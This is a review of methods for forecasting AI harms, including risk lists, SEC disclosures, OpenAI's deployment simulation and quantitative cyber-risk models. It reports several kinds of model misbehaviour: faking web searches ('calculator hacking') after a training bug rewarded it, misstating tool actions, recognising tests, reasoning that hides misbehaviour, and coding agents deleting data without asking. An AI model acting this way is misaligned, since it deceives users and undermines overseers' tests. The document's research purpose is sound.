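*Particip-AI* (2024) gives members of the public a more structured task. They imagine uses for AI in the near and far future. For each use, they describe the benefits, the harm if someone misused it, the harm if it worked badly, and what would follow if nobody developed it. The last question is useful because a list of harms alone leaves out what people would lose if a system were not released.

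Language models can also write the stories. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), a model writes a story about a particular harm in the news industry, then rewrites it as if a new law were in force, such as one requiring publishers to provide tools for identifying AI-generated articles. The two versions may help people think about the law, but they aren't evidence that the harm is likely, because the researchers told the model to write about it. Getting a probability from a story requires estimating each step separately.

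*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) compared the harms that several models generated with harms described in news articles. This comes closer to checking a list against actual events, although journalists also write about harms that have not happened.

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) tested a language model on a case based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the model advised a manager at a carmaker who was considering a way to cheat emissions tests. The model's first answer missed the danger. After the researchers had it work through simulated consequences, its answer warned of legal and reputational damage. They had removed names and dates to keep the model from recalling the real scandal, but its training data probably included accounts of the scandal, and it may have recognised the situation anyway. This is also only one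 case, and the researchers chose it knowing how it had ended.

### Lists compared with recorded incidents

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans about an imaginary chatbot. About half read only a description of a use, such as asking for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy, and said what could go wrong. The rest also read about a failure, such as a recipe containing nuts, and judged how likely it was.

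In the first group, 27% of answers mentioned invented facts and 28% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output. Very few mentioned malicious use, although it is common in recorded incidents. Yet when participants read about failures caused by how people use a chatbot, including malicious use, they tended to rate these as more likely than other failures. People may therefore recognise harms they would not have thought of, which is a good argument for tools like BLIP. As Li and colleagues point out, the survey's design may also partly explain why so few answers mentioned malicious use. Participants were mostly asked to imagine themselves as the user, and few people would imagine themselves committing fraud.

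Developers also write little about misuse. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares 37,401 mentions of risks in model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face, with two other collections. The MIT AI Risk Repository gathers risks from published frameworks, mostly by researchers, and the AI Incident Database gathers news reports of harm. Malicious use made up 22% of the incidents, 17% of the risks in the MIT repository and only 4% of the developers' mentions.

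Developers had thought of misuse, which made up about 1,500 (4%) of their 37,401 mentions, so "blind spot", the term Rao and colleagues use, seems too strong. They wrote about bias much more often, in 44% of mentions. Many were also repeating each other, since 96% of the model cards' risk sections were exact copies of another section.

Social, economic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks the researchers listed but 4% of incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that incident records undercount slow harms, so this difference doesn't show that the researchers were wrong.

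Experts have anticipated the broad categories of harm fairly well. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that earlier lists had already defined most of the harms in its collection of real incidents. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms into categories, without showing it any expert list. The resulting categories fully covered 13 of the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT repository, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power.

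The posts also revealed specific harms that the MIT list lacked, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion and algorithms that set unfair pay for delivery drivers. Reddit users are younger and more often male and American than the public, but complaints don't need to be representative to show that a harm exists. A check of the sorting found that about 30% of the posts the model had accepted were not about AI harm.

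The best test of foresight compares each incident with a list written before it. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) applied this test to the risk warnings that companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must give investors. They found 1,901 AI incidents for which the company had filed reports both before and after, and checked whether the company had named that kind of harm, again using the 24 kinds in the MIT repository.

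| When the company named the kind of harm | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 44.5% |
| Only before | 0.4% |
| Only after | 5.2% |
| Neither | 50.0% |

Companies had given earlier warning of 62% of system failures, such as wrong answers and security faults, but only 1% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. One incident without a warning was a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. When the researchers randomly shuffled the kinds of harm among each company's incidents in a given year, 29% of the social system harms matched an earlier warning, so chance does not explain the gap.

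Tesla had already warned of the kind of harm that occurred in 93% of its incidents, mostly because it had long told investors about accidents with its driver-assistance features. This fits the history of Collingridge's dilemma, in which regulators coped best with familiar kinds of harm.

These filings are an imperfect record of what companies foresaw, because companies have to tell investors only about risks that could matter financially. Google's staff, for example, may have known that a change to search could ruin a small newspaper. The study can therefore show that a harm was undisclosed, but not that it was unanticipated in Merton's sense.

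The matching was also generous, since almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The share of incidents with no warning before or after fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but perhaps only because companies now name more kinds of risk. Because Allmendinger and colleagues started from incidents, they did not count warnings about harms that never happened.

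### Whether long lists hide the harms that matter

A company that warned of everything would never miss an incident, but its warnings would be useless. Cybersecurity warnings may have become less useful in this way. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which companies' warnings were associated with later breaches before 2011. The association weakened after new official guidance that year led companies to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed.

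Experts struggle to rank the harms. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the 24 kinds of risk in three rounds, letting them read each other's reasons and change their ratings. The five risks rated most severe all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. When each expert chose three top concerns, only 27% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th for severity.

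The ratings also suggested that few of the 24 risks would be safe to drop. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, within five years if nobody took further precautions.

Some procedures shorten the list of harms automatically. In *ECHO* (2025), crowd workers and a language model read short descriptions of AI systems and choose at most two harms for each. The procedure keeps the harms that at least half of them chose, or the most popular ones if none reaches half. Suppose one person in ten realises that the résumé tool will shut out parents returning to work, and the other nine choose privacy and racial bias. The results would then omit the harm to parents.

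*RiskRAG* (2025) ranks risks higher if they affect many uses of a model or have already led to incidents. This is sensible for familiar harms, but it gives a lower rank to harms that have not happened yet, however severe they might be.

The best argument for keeping a long list of possible harms is that nobody can measure a harm without naming it. OpenAI could report how many of its users showed signs of suicidal planning only because someone had decided to look for those signs. The argument seems right, but the name has to be specific enough that people can count cases of the harm. Rao and colleagues found model cards warning that a model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion", which nobody could turn into a rate. One card for a video-generating model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces". In a sense this anticipated the deepfake videos that fraudsters used to take thousands of dollars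 from immigrants in Canada, but a developer could not have worked out from it what to test.

An entry like "a fraudster makes a video of a real person to sell a fake investment" would be more useful than a vague one like "makes mistakes". A developer could test how often the model agrees to make such a video, and could count the attempts after release. Removing the vague entries would shorten the list with little loss and keep the rare and severe harms.

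Naming a harm can quickly lead to measuring it. Once Rowe and colleagues had a category for grief over discontinued AI companions, they could count the Reddit posts about it each month, and they found occasional spikes. To turn those counts into a probability, they would also need to know how many people had lost a companion, including those who did not post about it.

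## Tests before release, scored against what happened afterwards

Once a developer has named a kind of misbehaviour, it can predict how often a new model will misbehave in that way, then count how often it does after release. Ordinary safety tests are a poor basis for such a prediction, because they mostly use prompts that someone wrote, or picked from real conversations, to provoke misbehaviour. A model that fails 20% of these prompts might fail once in 1,000 ordinary conversations or once in a million.

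In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a method called deployment simulation on models from their own company, OpenAI. The method replays past conversations through an unreleased model and counts how often the model misbehaves. They then compared the predicted rates with the rates in real use, which provides unusually direct evidence on how much a developer can foresee.

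### How deployment simulation works

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for the population of Lagos and then asks what 3% of that would be. The simulation keeps both questions and the first answer, discards the second answer and has the new model write its own. The full procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
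2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list. For each kind they fix a grader, which is a set of instructions for another language model to judge whether a reply misbehaves. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders read a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

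The graders have to stay fixed between the fourth and fifth steps. Otherwise, a researcher who had seen the real data could adjust them until almost any forecast looked accurate.

Because the sample is random, it includes requests for recipes about as often as real use does, so the share of flagged replies is an estimate of the real rate. Nobody has to imagine the situations in which the model might go wrong, which people who write lists of harms tend to find difficult. But a person or program still has to recognise the misbehaviour when it appears.

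Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

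### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer may only want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. OpenAI already had a way to predict this for forbidden content, using difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this method with the simulation in cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 92% of these cases and the difficult prompts in 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

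Those percentages stand for 12 and 7 cases out of 13. Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts missed concerned extremist content. Neither the old model nor the new one failed any of the prompts on that topic, so the test predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three models, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a log scale, where a tenfold miss counts the same for a rare problem as for a common one. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

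A high correlation is partly easy to get, though. ChatGPT produces forbidden sexual content much more often than extremist content whichever model is running, so someone who simply repeated the old model's rates would also do well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat that simple forecast overall. Some of its 20 forecasts were excellent and others were poor, as these six show:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
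|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues scored each forecast *p* against the number *K* of flagged replies in a sample of *N*:

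score = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

The score is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals the real rate *K*/*N*. The simulation scored better than the old rates for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse. The scoring rule weights common misbehaviour heavily, so a few kinds decided the result. Excluding invented facts, the simulation's average would have been slightly better, so the result is best described as a draw.

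The simulation was closer than the old rate to the rate after release for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. This is encouraging, since developers most need to know about large changes. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much, so it can't use the simulation for those and the old rates for the rest.

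The error in the forecast for emotional reliance is worrying. The forecast was for a slight fall in replies that encourage a user to depend on the chatbot, but the actual rate rose to about two and a half times its previous level.

OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered", meaning that the researchers recorded them before seeing the results. According to the paper, the team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the real outcomes. The forecasts in the table come from the second set, so the team could not have fitted them to those outcomes. But anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set, which did not clearly beat either the old rates or the difficult prompts.

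The second set did beat the difficult prompts. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a lead this large would be 4.7%. Williams and colleagues decline to treat this as confirmation because they corrected mistakes in the analysis after seeing the outcomes. Those corrections made their own method look worse, which is some reason to trust the rest of the analysis.

### Calculator hacking

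Unlike earlier models, GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Someone who asked for 3% of the population of Lagos might see a search and assume that the answer came from a source. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking. In a December 2025 post that the forum user Jayjader quotes, the company blamed a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web. Calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in use, though it probably did not harm users who got the right answer.

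Williams and colleagues later audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1 by replaying conversations from GPT-5, and they found calculator hacking. OpenAI could therefore have discovered the behaviour before any customer encountered it. This is evidence that a developer can find a problem nobody had thought of, but it is a single success, it involved a fairly common kind of misbehaviour, and the audit was run after the fact.

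For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. A kind that occurred in 3 of every 100,000 replies would have appeared about 20 times in that sample, and almost certainly at least 10 times. Williams and colleagues conclude that probably no new kind of misbehaviour was that common. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the audit always detects anything that appears at least 10 times.

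Finding calculator hacking was easier than predicting its rate. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

Such a miss may have occurred because people started asking GPT-5.4 different things, or because the simulation differed from the real ChatGPT. To find out which, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay real conversations that people had already had with it. Since these contained the questions people actually asked, any remaining error beyond chance had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors, including this one. If it had been perfectly realistic, the largest error for any of the 20 kinds would have been a factor of about 2.5.

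Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected. This would plausibly affect the results for calculator hacking more than those for harassment, because calculator hacking depends on what happens when the model opens a browser.

Realism is harder to achieve for AI agents, which can edit files and send messages. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to predict, so a second language model simulates each tool's response. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, then asked another model to identify the real session in each pair of real and simulated ones. The judging model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time at first. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the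 original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would with customers, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner during emissions tests. OpenAI says such detection has already influenced the results of some alignment tests, which look for behaviour the developer did not intend.

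Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It identified 98.9–100% of ordinary test sessions as tests, depending on the type of test. These sessions contained obvious clues. Some questions read like an exam, and some asked for the answer in a file called "solution.py". GPT-5.2 also labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because the user was informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports that it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, so it apparently could not distinguish them from real ones.

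A model that can recognise a test when asked does not necessarily think about being tested unprompted. References to being in an alignment test appeared in GPT-5.2's written reasoning in 1.2–26.8% of alignment-test sessions, but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

Newer models may be more likely to recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on coding sessions by the company's staff. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models.

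Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested, so test awareness that the models expressed does not seem to explain the improvement. But a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour. This is a problem for the whole method because the graders for dishonesty rely on that reasoning. For example, they judge that a model has invented a fact when its reasoning indicates that the claim is untrue.

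### What outsiders can estimate

Researchers outside OpenAI do not have its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to let researchers publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models to predict how often the models would misbehave. The predicted rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

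This is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. Outsiders are also handicapped because companies rarely show them a model's full reasoning. When the researchers hid this reasoning from the graders, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

A companion article, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports that 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were much larger for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, because few people used chatbots that way in 2023. Predictions about models hiding their uncertainty also became much worse without access to the models' reasoning.

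Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a testing tool made by the AI company Anthropic, and the two methods ranked them the same way in 53 of 55 pairs. This is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke dangerous behaviour. It may mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or that Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. The judge was an OpenAI model, which might favour OpenAI's own models.

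An outsider can therefore make a rough estimate, but only the company has the data to measure its error. OpenAI found the average error, a factor of 2.44, by comparing the estimates with private data. The error might be different for another company's chatbot, whose users may ask for different things. Other companies could make the same comparison and publish the error without releasing any conversations.

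### Predicted rates in system cards

OpenAI has begun to include these forecasts in the system cards it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that 56 of every 100,000 replies would break the company's harassment policy. It called the method experimental and warned that some estimates had significant biases. The figure describes the model without OpenAI's other safeguards, which the company expected to reduce the real rate.

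In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol at 8.6 per 100,000, 85% below the figure in the earlier document. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had changed the simulation considerably in between. When it ran both models through the new version, it predicted about the same amount of forbidden content from each. The only changes that seemed unlikely to be chance were a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in bad responses about mental health.

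The changes to the simulation also kept OpenAI from fairly checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use, so it published them without scoring them. The company says it will prioritize such checks. A rule requiring developers to publish predictions would also need to make them keep the old graders and simulation running until someone had scored those predictions.

The July card reports how well the new simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's real rates of misbehaviour from the model's own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. This is a useful check on the simulation's realism, but it is easier than forecasting because the model was already in use.

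In simulations of work by OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a coding agent, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI's monitoring of its staff's real use of the model provided a partial check on this result, and showed increases of similar size.

### Extrapolating to failures too rare to see

Some failures are too rare to appear even in a large simulation. An earlier paper, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), proposed a way to predict them and tested it on older Claude models from Anthropic. The zero-failure bound uses only the fact that no test failed, but Jones and colleagues also measured how close each test came to failing.

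A chatbot that refuses a request for instructions to make a poison might have had a 1% chance of answering, or a one in a billion chance. A developer can tell these apart by asking the same question thousands of times. Once the developer has measured this chance for many queries, it can rank them and see how quickly the highest chance rises as the number of queries grows.

Let *pₙ* be the chance of misbehaviour for the worst query in *n*, meaning the level that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues convert each chance *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They then borrow a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. For the highest scores, they assume that

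log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative. At the worst query in *n*, that share is 1/*n*, so −log *n* = *a*ψₙ + *b*. Rearranging gives

ψₙ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

(The paper prints this with −*b* in place of +*b*, apparently by mistake.) Since −log *p* = e^(−ψ), it follows that

−log *pₙ* = *C* × *n*^(1/*a*),

where *C* is a constant. Because *a* is negative, every tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −log *p* by the same fraction.

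Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. In logs to base 10, −log *p* has gone from 3 to 2, so the fraction is two thirds:

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ *p* for the worst one | Chance of a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 12.9% |

A developer who tested only 1,000 queries would have found none that worked more than one time in 100. Among 100,000 queries, the developer should expect to find one that works about one time in eight, and users could share that query.

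Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores. In their main experiment, a language model wrote queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a log scale, was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

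The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. A method that underestimates a third of the time can support delaying a release, but it is weak support for calling a model safe.

For most of these tests, the researchers calculated the chance that the model would produce one exact harmful sentence. This takes little compute but leaves out other ways of saying the same thing. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word from the instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

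Jones and colleagues also estimated the chance that at least one of many queries gets a dangerous answer, which can be high even if each query is unlikely to get one. If each of 100,000 independent queries has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

All of these experiments used a small batch of artificial queries to predict the results of a larger batch of the same kind. They show that extrapolation can work when only the number of queries changes. A real attacker changes tactics after a refusal, and a trend fitted to the earlier queries may not fit the new ones. The larger batches were also at most about 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

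### Harm, new uses and the rarest failures

Deployment simulation measures all its rates per reply. GPT-5.4 misstated what its tools had done in about 207 of every 100,000 replies, so a person who received 1,000 typical replies in a year would have seen about two such misstatements. The simulation cannot show whether they harmed that person, because it stops at the new model's reply, and no user reads it, believes it or acts on it. A grader can flag a reply that encourages emotional reliance, but it cannot observe whether a user withdraws from friends over the next six months.

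Old conversations are also a poor guide to how models will behave in new uses. Replaying them worked fairly well from one GPT-5 model to the next because people kept using ChatGPT in much the same way. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents based on GPT-6 Astra that work continuously, each with its own computer and browser. Dots need other kinds of tests. In one, OpenAI gave a dot a chain of related tasks and checked whether it wrongly carried information or permissions from one task into another. Moderate violations appeared in 8.6% of the samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI designed these tasks to be hard, so the percentages do not predict how often violations will occur in real use. But replaying single replies from ordinary chats would not have revealed that violations become more common as the chain gets longer.

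Even for familiar uses, OpenAI says its simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 billion replies a year, a failure just below that threshold would happen almost 500,000 times. That many mildly rude answers might be tolerable, but even one reply containing usable instructions for a biological weapon would not be.

Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rare failures by replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong and correcting the estimate for the biased sample. This could make considerably rarer failures detectable. But it would only work for failures that a past conversation could trigger, and nobody may yet have had a reason to ask about a new model's most dangerous ability.

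## Risk models that trace the steps from a model to a harm

Deployment simulation stops at a model's reply. Analysts can estimate the chance of a later harm, such as an expensive cyberattack, by building a risk model. They break the path to the harm into steps and give each step a probability. Some of these probabilities come from records or tests, and the rest are judgements.

### Fault trees and event trees

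Nuclear and aerospace engineers developed this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, in the mid-twentieth century. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of diagram it relies on.

A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. In the hospital where AI programs summarise notes and draft prescriptions, the accident might be that a patient with an allergy receives penicillin. This happens only if the drafting program prescribes penicillin and the pharmacist misses the mistake, so an AND gate joins the two failures. The program might prescribe penicillin because the summary left out the allergy or the program ignored a correct summary, so an OR gate joins these causes. If causes A and B are independent, the probability of at least one is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

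An event tree starts with the first thing to go wrong and works forwards. Suppose the summaries leave out a penicillin allergy 100 times a year, the drafting program prescribes penicillin in 10% of these cases, and the pharmacist misses 20% of those prescriptions. The hospital should then expect 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 patients a year to receive penicillin despite their allergy.

Each probability must account for the earlier steps. If the pharmacist relies on the same faulty summary, the miss rate might be 90%, and the expected number of patients would be nine.

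Both diagrams include only the failures that someone thought of. Jackson and colleagues argue that this approach works well for reactors, whose failures engineers can mostly specify in advance, but poorly for AI systems that people can use for almost anything. Perrow would have doubted that it works well even for reactors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, which is the first step towards drawing such diagrams.

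Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the method to AI in 2025. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors go through a system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, the things it can access and the parts of society it could affect. They ask how each could lead to harm, either because the system is good at something or because it is bad at it. They then trace paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Finally, they assign each risk to a band instead of a single probability and record their assumptions.

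Governments already use bands for other dangers. Touzet and colleagues cite Britain's National Risk Register, which compares pandemics with cyberattacks by putting both into categories of likelihood and impact.

When the evidence is thin, it is more honest to give a band such as "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 a year" than a single figure such as "one in 3,200". But bands are awkward to add up. Ten separate risks in that band could total anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 100 a year, and a regulator might well accept a risk at the low end of that range and reject one at the high end.

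### A model of AI-assisted cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made one of the first systematic attempts to put numbers on every step. They estimated how much economic damage attackers would do each year with and without AI, using this formula:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success.

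Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 6%, there will be 60 successes instead of 50, and the expected annual loss will rise by $20 million to $120 million.

Murray and colleagues worked in six steps:

1. They chose nine scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. These ranged from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to governments spying on each other.
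2. They divided each attack into stages, all of which had to succeed.
3. They estimated the risk without AI, using sources such as police reports and security companies' data.
4. They chose tests of AI ability that might indicate how much a model would help.
5. They asked experts how each number in the formula would change if attackers had an AI that could pass tests of a given difficulty.
6. They combined the estimates by simulation.

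One scenario was ransomware against small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. The estimate without AI was 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to about $102 million of damage a year.

The 6.4% is also a product of the chances at each stage, because every stage has to succeed. Ten stages with a 76% chance each would give the same figure. A little help at every stage can raise the overall chance a lot. If AI raised each of those ten chances to 80%, the overall chance would rise to 10.7%.

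Murray and colleagues checked this estimate against data on ransom payments. In their model, the roughly 100 criminals in the 10 groups collected about $20 million a year. Scaling that up to an estimated 3,000 such criminals gives $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million in worldwide ransom payments that the company Chainalysis reported for 2024. This is encouraging, but ransoms make up only about a fifth of the damage in the model, and the rest is the cost of recovery.

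The tests of AI ability came from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. For each number in the formula, the researchers picked one benchmark and five of its tasks, from easy to hard. An expert then considered, for example, how many groups would attack small businesses if criminals had an AI that could do one of these tasks and all the easier ones.

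A benchmark score therefore affects the model only through an expert's opinion of what it implies. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), says that it would be desirable to map AI capabilities directly to risk, but nobody has the data to do so. The benchmarks were sometimes poorly suited to the quantities being estimated. Murray and colleagues based their estimates of ransom size on Cybench, although they concede that ransoms may have little to do with either benchmark.

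Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part. For each question, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. Asking in this order is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discussed their reasoning online and made a second set of estimates. This procedure is a version of the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s.

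The ransomware scenario alone required up to 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. One human expert reviewed its answers for implausible values.

### How the model carried uncertainty through

To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many thousands of times. The resulting spread of possible losses shows how much the experts' uncertainty and disagreements affect the total.

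All the values in each round come from the same expert because one person's estimates tend to be related. Someone who thinks AI will attract many more criminals may also think that more of their attacks will succeed. Combining one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's estimate of their success rate would hide some of the most extreme possibilities.

For quantities such as the number of attackers, Murray and colleagues used a distribution with the average

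(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6,

where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. If an expert thinks 10 groups are most likely but allows for anything from 5 to 45, the average is (5 + 40 + 45) / 6 = 15. If the range is only 8 to 12, the average is 10. The best guess is the same in both cases, but the wider range gives an expected loss 50% higher.

### What the cyber model found

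With the best AI available in October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateurs sending fraudulent emails. The estimate rose further for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Depending on the scenario, AI mainly increased the number of attacks, their success rate or the damage. It did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

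In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by governments and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones. As in the example of the criminal groups, this can lower the average even if the best guess stays the same, so part of the fall may be an artefact of the ranges.

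The human and simulated experts could be compared only on ransomware against small businesses. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

This cannot show which group was closer to the truth. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could do harder tasks, which makes little sense because that AI could also do the easier ones. But one human expert apparently overlooked the estimate without AI and gave a figure only a third as high.

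The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same model. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a later paper on this approach, cites research in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. Jackson and colleagues add that it is somewhat circular to ask AI systems how dangerous AI systems are.

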